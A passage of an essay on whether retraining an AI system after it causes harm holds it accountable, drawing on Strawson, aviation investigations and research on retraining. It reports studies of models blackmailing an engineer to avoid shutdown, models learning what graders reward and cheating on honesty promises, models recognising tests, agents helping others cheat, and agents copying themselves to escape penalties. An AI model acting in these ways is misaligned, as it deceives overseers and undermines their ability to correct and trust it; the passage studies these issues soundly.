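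That result matters most when other people can retrain the model, which anyone can do once the developer has released the weights. If the developer keeps the weights and checks every later version, suppressing the knowledge may be enough for ordinary use, though later training might still bring it back by accident.

Anthropic has described another approach, which confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules within a model that a developer can switch on or off. Switching a module off is more like restricting access to the knowledge than removing it, because the knowledge remains in the module. A developer would have to plan for this before training, so it cannot fix a model in which that knowledge is already mixed with everything else.

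None of this would have helped the mother. The agent needed to know about both strengths of paracetamol, and its mistake was deciding which one she had.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

Some of the best evidence on how far the effects of retraining extend comes from a developer correcting its own models. In 2025 researchers gave models from several companies fictional dilemmas in which, for example, an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause of this behaviour and tried to fix it.

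They concluded that Anthropic's safety training had a gap because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no examples of Claude using tools. In the dilemmas, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included much science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

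The obvious remedy was to train on dilemmas like those in the test. The researchers generated tens of thousands of them and first used about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted temptation. They then tried answers in which the assistant made the same choice but also explained the ethics of it. A further dataset left such dilemmas out altogether and had the assistant advise people who faced ethical problems of their own. The results are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

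| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant resists and explains why | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Showing the model the right choice thousands of times had surprisingly little effect. The quality of the explanation mattered much more. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice dataset to match Claude's constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

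Training on cases like those in the test also made the test less useful. Kutasov and colleagues found that this training lowered the misbehaviour score on the test without improving results in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. If a pharmacy developer trained its agent on thousands of paracetamol conversations, the agent might likewise get a perfect score on paracetamol and still guess which insulin pen a customer uses.

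Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and other attempts to teach good character have been less successful. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment on a model similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, another on the same number about systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no separate safety training.

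On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the versions scored in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the version that had read about good behaviour and the one that had read about bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version that had read neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, all three had nearly the same average score. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject at all may have mattered more than whether the fictional AI behaved well or badly.

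Kutasov and colleagues also used documents and stories, and they reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19. Their material described Claude's constitution and character and was followed by example conversations, whereas OpenAI used one collection of fictional scenarios written by other researchers. The difference in results may come from the content, the later training or the models, and neither experiment separates these possible causes.

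The evidence is more encouraging for faults that researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design corrections for ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best corrections also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. So narrow training can have broader effects, at least when there is a good benchmark to train against.

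Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Learning what the grader wants

A grader assigns every reward, so a model can learn about the grader as well as the task. A model that works out what the grader rewards and acts on it is a reward-seeker. This differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*) describes a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected answers into its code. It decides that a grader would probably notice, so it does the work properly. The result is what the designers wanted, but it gives little confidence about what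 the model would do if nobody were checking.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which OpenAI's leaders valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

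A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap due to what the model had learned about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The researchers also tested harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set those other authorities against one another. The invented documents could also have influenced the models in other ways, such as by making honesty a more prominent subject, but it is hard to explain this pattern by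 that alone.

The finding may not hold for every model. On 4 December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same method did not show the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 has a different training history from o3, so the result is more a limit on how widely the o3 finding applies than a reason to doubt it.

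A penalty may change only what the model predicts graders will reward in that kind of situation. The pharmacy agent might learn that graders check for the question about the bottle, and keep guessing about everything it predicts they won't check. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model would be hard to correct by further training. As long as it predicts the grader accurately, it scores as well as a model that does the right thing for its own sake, so the grader has nothing to penalise.

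A reward-seeking strategy might spread during training because guessing what the grader wants can help in almost any task, whereas a trick for passing one set of programming tests earns a reward only on those tests. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, training on a wide enough range of tasks can make reward-seeking the dominant strategy, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

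That seems at odds with Anthropic's experience. Kutasov and colleagues found that their safety training worked better when they varied it by adding tool descriptions and more complicated instructions. Both results could be right. Varied training reinforces whatever is rewarded across all the tasks, which could be good judgement if the graders recognise it, or skill at predicting what graders will reward if they do not. A developer that adds variety without improving its graders may therefore strengthen that skill instead of good judgement.

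### Showing that a correction worked

A good test score after retraining is weaker evidence than it looks, even if the model has learned nothing about graders. The pharmacy agent originally caused a serious overdose in ten out of every million answers. In 20,000 test conversations resembling ordinary ones, the uncorrected agent would average 0.2 such errors and have about an 82 per cent chance of making none, so a clean result would hardly distinguish the new agent from the old one. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen below 2.5 in a million, the developer would need about 1.2 million conversations without a serious error.

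Waiting for real cases is slow as well as dangerous. At 400,000 questions a year, the old agent would cause about four serious overdoses. By chance alone, about 9 per cent of years would have one or none.

The developer can learn much more from difficult cases. It could write several hundred conversations with families who have two bottles, and test both the old and new versions of the agent on each one. If the old version usually guesses and the new one usually asks, the retraining has changed the behaviour. Testers who had no part in the training should then try cases the developer did not prepare for, such as eye drops in two strengths or tablets for a dog. They should also check that the agent has not started refusing to discuss doses.

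A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research into models' inner workings, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's tests for misalignment but had become much better at noticing tests. Anthropic had also trained it on dilemmas resembling the company's blackmail test. Its excellent scores could therefore reflect familiarity with the cases, awareness of being tested, better values or some mixture, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

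Reading the model's written reasoning can help, but it is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team wants to directly monitor what happens inside a model and find the root causes of bad behaviour. A developer could also use Højmark and colleagues' method and teach copies of the corrected agent that graders no longer care about the bottle. If those copies stopped asking, the correction had depended on the grader.

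The most convincing evidence that a correction worked would be a known cause, a correction aimed at that cause, and better behaviour on cases unlike those in the training, including cases with nothing to suggest they are tests. No single result would settle the question. Anthropic's account of blackmail comes fairly close to providing this evidence, although Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safe behaviour in every situation.

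### Whether it is still the same model

In one sense, any retraining produces a different model, even if the developer sells it under the old name, because it creates a new file of weights. Engineers can identify such a file by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, which will almost certainly change if even one weight changes. A rollback restores the earlier file, with the same hash, so the restored model is the earlier one.

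A retrained model may still be very similar to the original. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how the weights of eight models changed under seven training methods. Keeping only the dominant direction of change recovered over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during training in mathematics. The features changed mostly in the later layers, and the main effect was more formatting, such as breaks between steps and markers around answers. The model's representation of the problems' content changed much less.

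Both studies concern training meant to improve a model's abilities, so their findings may not apply when a developer corrects bad conduct. They do suggest that a retrained model can keep nearly everything its predecessor had learned. Retraining that changes so little overall can still greatly alter the behaviour that caused the harm, or it can barely affect it.

Sometimes the developer never corrects the model that erred. Anthropic applied its new methods to later models, beginning with Opus 4.5. A customer who switched from Claude 4 to Opus 4.5 would have a better-behaved system, but it would be a different model from the same family.

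The system that advised the mother also includes instructions, filters, tools and stored records, as well as the model's weights. If the chain installs a new model but keeps its notes on customers, she could come back to an agent with different weights and a record of her last conversation. If it deletes the notes and keeps the old model, she would be talking to the model that gave her the wrong dose, but it would have no record of that advice.

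## Whether correcting a system holds it accountable

The developer could truthfully tell the mother that it had corrected the fault, whichever version of the agent she met. When a human pharmacist gives a child the wrong dose, people usually expect an explanation and an apology as well as a correction. They may stay angry for years, and a professional body may take away the pharmacist's licence. Retraining might be the equivalent of all this for an AI agent, or it might be closer to routine maintenance on an appliance.

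### Resentment and treatment

Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) offers a useful way to distinguish correcting a system from holding it accountable. Strawson tried to settle a dispute over whether blame and punishment would still make sense if earlier causes determined everything people did. One side said they would, because they regulate behaviour in useful ways. The other side felt that this left out what mattered most, that the wrongdoer must deserve them. Strawson agreed that something was missing, but he looked for it in everyday feelings rather than in a theory of free will.

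If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the attitudes other people show towards us, and Strawson called them reactive attitudes. People also feel indignation on behalf of others, and guilt about what they have done. All these feelings reflect a demand that people treat one another with some goodwill.

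Excuses such as "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" remove the resentment about one injury but leave that demand for goodwill in place. "He's only a child" suspends the demand. People then tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as a subject for policy or treatment, to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". They may pity him, fear him or negotiate with him, but they cannot resent or forgive him, and they can only pretend to reason with him.

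A company whose AI agent has made a mistake may offer both kinds of excuse. The pharmacy chain might say that the agent couldn't see the bottle, which is the first kind and would suit a pharmacist giving advice by telephone. It might also say that the agent is only software, which is the second kind. The chain cannot comfortably rely on both. If the agent is only software, its ignorance excuses nobody, and the mother can ask why the chain let software that couldn't see the bottle advise on doses.

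Retraining fits Strawson's description of the objective attitude almost word for word. The argument that it therefore holds nobody accountable goes like this:

1. To hold someone accountable is to make a demand of them and to treat a failure to meet it as theirs to answer for.
2. Retraining changes a model's behaviour without making any such demand. The grader's score moves the weights whether or not the model understands what was wrong with its answer.
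3. So retraining, by itself, does not hold the model accountable.

The second premise needs qualifying, because developers now train models on explanations as well as penalties. This is more like telling a child why lying is wrong than like adjusting a machine. But developers don't wait to find out whether the model is persuaded, and a developer that wanted the opposite conduct could use the same method with the opposite explanations.

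A regulator can hold a water company to account without resenting anyone, which one could also raise as an objection to the first premise. But the argument does not depend on anyone being angry. Bovens's definition does not mention feelings, but it does require the actor to explain and justify its conduct, and nobody can sensibly ask that of something they regard only as an object of treatment.

Strawson did not think the objective attitude was always a mistake. People sometimes adopt it towards normal adults, as a refuge from the strain of a relationship, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity, but he thought they could not keep it up for long. An engineer can probably keep it up towards a model indefinitely, though someone who talks to the model every evening may find it harder.

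### Punishment that aims at improvement

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, also starts from Strawson but is more open to holding AI systems responsible. On this view, responsibility depends largely on how people respond to one another, and they respond differently to different kinds of agent. Punishment is one such response, and it can aim to improve the offender. If restricting an AI system or rewriting its code improves its conduct, doing so can be a way of holding it to account.

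Tigard points out that states already punish corporations with fines, although a corporation is unlikely to respond with anything like remorse. This is a good objection to the view that only creatures with feelings can answer for what they do. But a corporation can send a director to explain its conduct, have lawyers dispute the charge, and change its plans because it expects a fine, while retraining a model involves none of these.

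Tigard concedes that these ways of holding machines responsible differ from the fuller responsibility that people ascribe to one another, and expects them to work less well on a system more intelligent than people. A follow-up article, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), adds that responsibility lies mainly within the human community, even though that community now contains artificial agents. So the disagreement is partly about how broadly to use the word "responsible". This becomes a practical problem if a developer uses the word in the broader sense and its customer understands it in the ordinary one.

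In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign for practical reasons. They write that sanctions can deter other agents, satisfy people's need for justice, take a faulty system out of operation and, perhaps most importantly, bring about reform. In an AI system, a sanction acts as corrective feedback that lets the system learn from its error.

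Even if every sanction on an AI system gives it corrective feedback, it does not follow that all corrective feedback is a sanction. A thermostat gives a boiler corrective feedback without sanctioning it. Leibo and colleagues do not equate the two. They imagine agents with known identities and stated obligations, so that somebody can say which obligation an agent has breached before imposing a sanction. Ordinary retraining does not require anyone to identify a breach.

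They also compare blame with credit assignment, the problem in machine learning of working out which parts of a large system contributed to an error so that training can adjust them. The comparison explains little about blame, because the algorithm changes a weight whenever the change would reduce the error, and a weight cannot defend itself. It is more helpful when applied to companies, since an agent may combine a model from one firm, further training from another and data from a third. If the pharmacy chain deals with every complaint itself and never tells the developer, the developer cannot learn from the complaints.

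Leibo and colleagues link reform to corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility is valuable, but it is not quite what people want from someone they are holding to account. A perfectly corrigible agent might say that it disagreed with a complaint, but it would submit to retraining even if the complaint was unfair. A pharmacist, by contrast, should be able to get an unfair complaint dismissed.

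### Blame as a way of changing conduct

A more general defence of correction draws on instrumentalist theories, which justify blame by the better conduct it produces. McGeer (2014) reads even Strawson this way, calling his position "avowedly consequentialist", meaning that it defends a practice by its results. Conscious Entities (2016), a philosophy blog, quotes a suggestion that harm caused by robots could create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it. Those who already think that punishment should aim at reducing harm might then find it easier to persuade others.

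Retraining can improve the conduct of a model that has done nothing wrong, which is a problem for the argument that it can replace blame. That argument holds that blame exists to improve conduct and that retraining does so more reliably. Suppose the paracetamol manufacturer had printed the wrong strength on a batch of bottles. The agent asks the mother for the strength on the label and gives the correct dose for it, but the child is still harmed. The developer might sensibly train the agent to ask for the batch number as well. Nobody would call this unfair to the agent, but disciplining a blameless pharmacist would be unfair even if it made every pharmacist in the country more careful.

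Tigard acknowledges this kind of difficulty, citing the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's worry that theories based on consequences may not properly distinguish wrongdoers from other people. A forum holding someone to account has to ask whether they did wrong, even if it finds they did not, but engineers can correct a system without deciding whether it did wrong.

An instrumentalist can reply that a practice may be justified by its overall results while its rules still protect the innocent in each case, as the rules of a criminal court do. This is a good reply, but it does not show that retraining a system holds it accountable. It implies that accountability has rules about hearings and findings that serve a purpose of their own, and a developer can retrain a model without following any of them.

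Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that blaming people is largely a way of training them. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match, and the friend finds out and resents it. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment is not what made it wrong. According to Gogoshin, the direct effect of the resentment is to sting, which makes the man less likely to do it again.

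Gogoshin adds that people cannot see one another's motives, and that the explanations they give afterwards are often rationalisations. Praise and blame therefore mostly reinforce outward behaviour. Parents condition small children openly, and adults do much the same to each other. On this account, a robot that could reliably follow moral rules would meet the standard of responsibility that people actually apply to adults, even if they claim to apply a higher one.

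There is a good deal of truth in this, but the friend's resentment does more than hurt the man. As Gogoshin says, he can also learn from it that he may now owe his friend some remorse, an apology or a promise to do better. He can also reply to it. If he had stayed in the bar with a stranger who had collapsed until the ambulance came, he could say so, and the friend would probably stop resenting him. A model that receives a low score during training has no opportunity to explain itself.

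### What a model lacks

DeBardeleben thinks the important difference between correction and accountability comes before the act. A scientist whose physics simulation keeps failing could make it finish by loosening one of the checks, but that would hide a real error. The scientist knows they could later lose their reputation or their access to the computer for taking this shortcut. If an AI agent doing the same job takes it, people will investigate and may change the model or cut back its permissions, but the agent had no career to protect when it made the choice.

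DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around the system rather than on the component that selected the action. Disciplining the scientist and updating the model are both feedback, but DeBardeleben regards only the first as accountability, because it threatens the future of the one who acted. A company's legal liability gives it a reason to build better controls, but it does not remove the asymmetry, and the controls still have to stop the agent when it tries to take the shortcut.

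This argument assumes that present models have no stake that shapes their choices beforehand. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 weakens that assumption, because the judgement the model expected from its grader seemed to affect what it did. DeBardeleben would probably reply that predicting a consequence is different from bearing one, and the experiment does not show that the model minded what happened to it afterwards. Still, a predicted grade may have some of the same influence on a decision as a personal stake would, though only where the model expects to be graded.

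DeBardeleben also assumes that accountability has to work by deterrence. A housing clerk who carelessly closes a heating request on the afternoon before retiring has little to lose, but the housing association can still invite them back to explain what happened, and they may feel obliged to go. DeBardeleben's argument shows that updating a model does not deter it the way the threat of dismissal deters an employee, but it does not explain why the retired clerk could answer for the mistake when the model cannot.

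One explanation, from Sparrow, is that a machine cannot suffer. He considers ways of punishing an intelligent weapon, such as docking its wages, confining it, giving it electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it. These might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he thinks they would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If the machine later proved innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. Retraining does not meet that condition now. If the developer found that it had retrained the pharmacy agent because of a false complaint, it might restore the earlier version, but few people would expect it to apologise to the agent.

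In a note, Sparrow allows that punishment aimed at education and rehabilitation might not require suffering, depending on what must motivate people for them to improve. That leaves room for Tigard's view, and choosing between the two views depends on what punishment is for. Sparrow is also discussing moral responsibility, whereas a forum can hold someone to account without punishing them.

Cogley (2023), in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, answers Sparrow more directly. Cogley argues that engineers should want military robots to respond to moral considerations and to human criticism and blame, and thinks engineers will one day be able to build them. Cogley also argues that such robots would be blameworthy for their wrongs, and that there would be reasons to punish them, based both on the good effects of punishment and on its impact on the robot itself. To respond to criticism in the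 way this argument requires, a system would have to tell good criticism from bad. Present language models already respond to criticism in one sense, since they apologise and revise their answers when a user objects, but a model that flatters its users will do this even when the user is wrong.

Other philosophers see blame as a message that its target must be able to understand. Gogoshin reports Coleen Macnamara's version, in which understanding the message involves feeling guilty and expressing the guilt by making amends. *Robot Criminals*, a law review article, sets a lower requirement for criminal liability, which is that the robot can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. Convicting such a robot would publicly condemn the wrong and could ease the emotional harm to victims. Its manufacturers, trainers and owners would still face their own liability.

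The pharmacy agent can read the mother's complaint, summarise it accurately and apologise within seconds without ever being retrained, and the developer can retrain it without showing it the complaint. For retraining to be part of a conversation, the agent's reply would have to affect what happened next. A developer could arrange this by putting the complaint to the agent, checking its explanation against the records and using the result to decide what to change. That would be closer to a hearing, although the explanation might be unreliable and there would be no reason to assume that the agent felt guilt.

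Gogoshin doubts that a performance of guilt would satisfy the person who was harmed. People face the same disappointment with some human wrongdoers, including those struggling with addiction or mental disorder. Gogoshin therefore proposes "alternative accountability structures", meaning institutions that take on obligations the wrongdoer cannot meet and give the injured person somewhere to turn. In the paracetamol case, the pharmacy chain is already well placed to do this because it has the money, the records, and staff who can feel ashamed.

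### Offenders, children and dogs

Defenders of retraining can point out that people also combine accountability with improvement. A court that sends a violent man to an anger-management programme holds him to account and hopes he will become a better person. But he has first heard the charge and had a chance to answer it, and the court has found against him. On communicative theories of punishment, the court also uses the sentence to tell him that what he did was wrong, and the programme should help him see why.

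A man whom a court sends to a twelve-session programme on violence may complete it without changing his mind, because the programme works by trying to persuade him. Suppose a doctor could instead remove his temper by operating on his brain while he slept. The operation might prevent more violence than the programme does, but it would be odd to say that he had answered for what he did by undergoing it. Retraining an AI system is more like the operation than the programme, even when the training material contains reasons.

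Strawson discusses some relationships that fall between these two. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient, but aims to make that suspension unnecessary by helping the patient act on purposes he understands. Parents also have to combine the two attitudes, managing a small child while treating the child as someone who can be hurt, sorry or grateful. They treat the child this way as a rehearsal at first, and gradually come to do so in earnest.

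People treat a three-year-old's apology as a rehearsal because they expect her to make real ones when she is older, and because her parents will eventually stop training her. Training a model could be seen as a similar rehearsal, but nobody knows whether present models are at the beginning of any such development. Their developers also have good safety reasons for keeping the power to correct them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to accept it. This may be the right policy, but a child whose parents never gave up that power would not grow up to be accountable in the ordinary way.

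A dog can learn from correction without anyone thinking it has answered for what it did. If it bites a postman, its owner may train it, muzzle it or keep it behind a gate, much as a company might retrain an AI agent, add a filter or narrow its permissions. The postman may be glad of the muzzle, but he will still take his complaint to the owner.

### Investigations without blame

Aviation is the best example of an industry that has become safer by putting blame aside. Under international rules, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, because a mechanic who fears prosecution may not mention a bolt he was unsure about. Investigators temporarily adopt something like Strawson's objective attitude for reasons of policy. An AI developer might argue that it should likewise be free to find a fault, fix it and move on.

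But accident investigators do more than arrange a fix. They are supposed to be independent of the airline and the manufacturer. They recover the flight recorders, question the people involved, send a draft report to the countries concerned for comment and usually publish the final version. So the people involved have to give an account, and the investigators test it and judge what caused the accident. The investigators can leave out fault and compensation because other bodies deal with them. A regulator can ground the aircraft, a prosecutor can charge a reckless pilot, and relatives can sue.

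Software companies have borrowed part of this arrangement in the blameless post-mortem, a review in which staff explain how a failure happened without fear of punishment. This is a sensible way to run an engineering team, but the company usually conducts the review itself, chooses the questions and decides how much to publish. A manager can promise that nobody will lose their job over an honest mistake, but cannot waive blame on behalf of the injured child's family.

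DeBardeleben also warns against the temptation, in post-mortems of AI failures, to describe the model as if it were a member of the organisation who had made a mistake. A good review of a human error covers what the person did and the conditions that made the error likely. For an AI failure, DeBardeleben prefers to say that the deployer owns the deployment and the model is a component of it, so reviewers should ask what the system allowed that component to do. If a pharmacy chain gives "the agent misjudged the strength" as the root cause, it should also explain why the agent could give a dose without knowing the strength.

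### When a fix is an answer to the injured

The doubts about whether a model can suffer, understand blame or care about its future do not apply to the people who run the developer and the pharmacy chain. These people can explain their decisions and pay for the harm, but they may feel that they have done enough by fixing the product.

According to Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness admits to having shown an attitude that others could properly resent, and renounces it for the future. A fix can help with the renunciation. If the chain makes its agent ask about every bottle, and accepts the cost, it gives some evidence that it now takes children's doses more seriously. But the mother cannot tell from the improved agent whether the chain thinks it did wrong, believes it was unlucky or just hopes to attract more customers.

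The fix also protects other two-year-olds from an overdose that the mother's child has already had. This is easy to miss because companies and regulators tend to count future accidents, and by that measure a good fix does nearly all that is needed. The mother may care about other children too. Some bereaved parents campaign for years to have a dangerous product changed, and the fix may matter more to them than money. They would still have reason to be insulted if the company made the change without telling them.

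So a company can answer an injured person with a fix if it tells her what went wrong, what it changed as a result and how it knows the change works. She should also be free to say that this is not enough. The boiler firm instead used its fix as a reason to stop talking.

Sometimes a developer cannot answer each person separately. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI had no practical way to find everyone whose bad idea the model had encouraged. It published an explanation, which was about the best it could offer most of them. A company has a much weaker excuse for not answering an injured person individually when it has their name, address and purchase history.

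### A test for a company's response

These considerations suggest five questions to ask about what a company does after its AI system has harmed someone:

1. Did the company give an account of what happened and why?
2. Could the injured person, or someone acting for them, contest that account?
3. Did somebody outside the company judge its conduct?
4. Did the consequences depend on that judgement?
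5. Did the injured person receive any repair, such as treatment, compensation or an apology?

The first four questions concern accountability, and the last concerns what the injured person gets. To answer the fourth, it helps to ask whether the company would have done the same thing whatever the forum had concluded. If a forum finds no fault and so imposes no penalty, the answer to the fourth question is still yes, because a different finding would have led to a different result.

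The paracetamol case could continue in three ways. In the first, the developer notices the overdose while reviewing conversations, retrains the agent and includes the new version in a routine update. The release notes list "improvements to medicine advice", but nobody contacts the family.

In the second, the chain and the developer publish a joint post-mortem two weeks later. They explain that the agent relied on an old purchase record, that nobody had tested it on families with two bottles, and that the agent now asks which bottle the parent is using. The chain answers some questions from journalists and declines others.

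In the third, the mother sues the chain on her child's behalf. The chain has to hand over its records, and her lawyer questions the people who approved the agent. The court finds the chain careless, awards damages, and orders it to stop giving children's doses until the agent asks about the strength. Courts more often award only money in injury claims, so the order to fix the agent might have to come from a regulator.

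| Question | Silent patch | Published post-mortem with a fix | Court-ordered fix and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was an account given? | No | Yes, to the public | Yes, to the court and the family |
| Could the family contest it? | No | Partly, since the chain need not reply | Yes |
| Did an outsider judge the conduct? | No | Informally, if readers did | Yes |
| Did the consequences depend on that judgement? | No | Only any damage to reputation | Yes |
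| Was there repair? | No | Not for this child | Partly, through money for care |

The silent patch does worst on accountability, but it might protect more children than the lawsuit because the developer could release it within days. The chain can act quickly and still be accountable by making the agent ask about the bottle this evening, keeping a copy of the old version and its records, and then explaining itself to the family.

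A published post-mortem can fall almost anywhere between the other two responses. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update was informative, but OpenAI decided what to include. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face was more open to challenge because METR could question staff and ask for more records, though it could not impose anything. The pharmacy chain could go further than either by letting an independent pharmacist examine its records, answering the family's questions in writing and agreeing to pay whatever an arbitrator awarded.

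The court case does well partly because it reaches a judgment, which a confidential settlement before the trial would have prevented. But a lawsuit can produce a less candid account than a no-blame investigation, because lawyers advise witnesses not to volunteer information. An injured person may need both an investigator whom engineers will talk to freely and a court that can make the company pay.

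The same questions have more awkward answers when they are asked about the agent instead of the company. During retraining, a grader scores what the agent does, and the change to the agent's weights depends on that score. If the agent writes out its reasoning, it produces something like an account. But it cannot contest the score, and the developer could discard the reasoning without affecting the update. The grader also usually judges conduct other than what caused the harm. The developer may retrain the agent on thousands of invented conversations about paracetamol and does not have to include the mother's.

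## Penalties aimed at the AI system itself

An agent that cannot answer for its actions might still avoid an act that would make it lose something it needs. Some lawyers and computer scientists have therefore proposed penalties for AI systems themselves, including fines, cancelled registrations and criminal convictions. A deterrent has to influence the agent before it acts, unlike retraining, which follows a failure.

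### When a penalty deters

In the economics of crime, an actor who weighs costs against benefits refrains from an act when:

p × S > G

Here p is the chance that the act leads to the penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and G is what the actor gains.

Suppose a furniture importer uses an AI agent to book sea freight and gives it an account to spend on the job. By understating the weight of a container, which can make a ship unstable, the agent would save £2,000 and could spend it the same day on another booking. The port weighs one container in twenty. If the declared weight is false, the port takes £60,000 from the agent's account a month later. The expected penalty is £3,000, so an agent that tries to make its money go as far as possible should declare the true weight. Small changes in the situation can undo this:

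| Situation | Chance that cheating leads to the loss | Amount lost | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account can cover the fine | 5% | £60,000 | £3,000 |
| The account holds only £10,000 | 5% | £10,000 | £500 |
| The importer is 90% likely to close the account before the fine arrives | 0.5% | £60,000 | £300 |
| The agent can tamper with most of the port's records | 1% | £60,000 | £600 |

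For a penalty to work, the agent needs something to lose, and most current agents own nothing. If the port fines the importer instead, the fine affects the agent's choice only if the agent is trying to save the importer money. Being switched off is a loss to an agent only if it interferes with something the agent is working towards.

The agent also has to take the penalty into account beforehand. A lorry driver remembers last year's fine, but a language model starting a new task has no record of one unless it was covered in training or somebody put it in the material the model reads. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect capable agents to adapt to legal penalties much as they adapt to other obstacles, such as by moving their work to the cloud when their computer is too slow. The three researchers have put a simulation online so that sceptics can change the payoffs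 and watch how language models respond. Models can respond to consequences they have been told about, as o3 did when it expected different things from its grader. It is less clear that an agent halfway through a long job would find out what the law on container weights requires.

Finally, the penalty has to reach the agent that made the choice. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving, so the law has to punish both.

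Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair of twins. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents gave up their own tasks to help others cheat, so deleting one of them might not have deterred the rest. An agent can also copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. Changing identity is much harder for people, who would have to replace their fingerprints and everyone who knows them.

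### Funds, titles and arrested ships

One way to give an agent something to lose is to require someone to set money aside. Under Roman law, a slave owner could give an enslaved person a fund (a *peculium*) to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they may cause. This could compensate victims even if the prospect of losing the money had no effect on the agent.

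Leibo and colleagues are particularly concerned about agents with no owner. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner dies. Maritime law faces a similar problem with ships, which can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can therefore arrest the ship itself and have it sold to pay a claim. They think a court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. Unlike a ship, however, an agent could leave a working copy of itself elsewhere.

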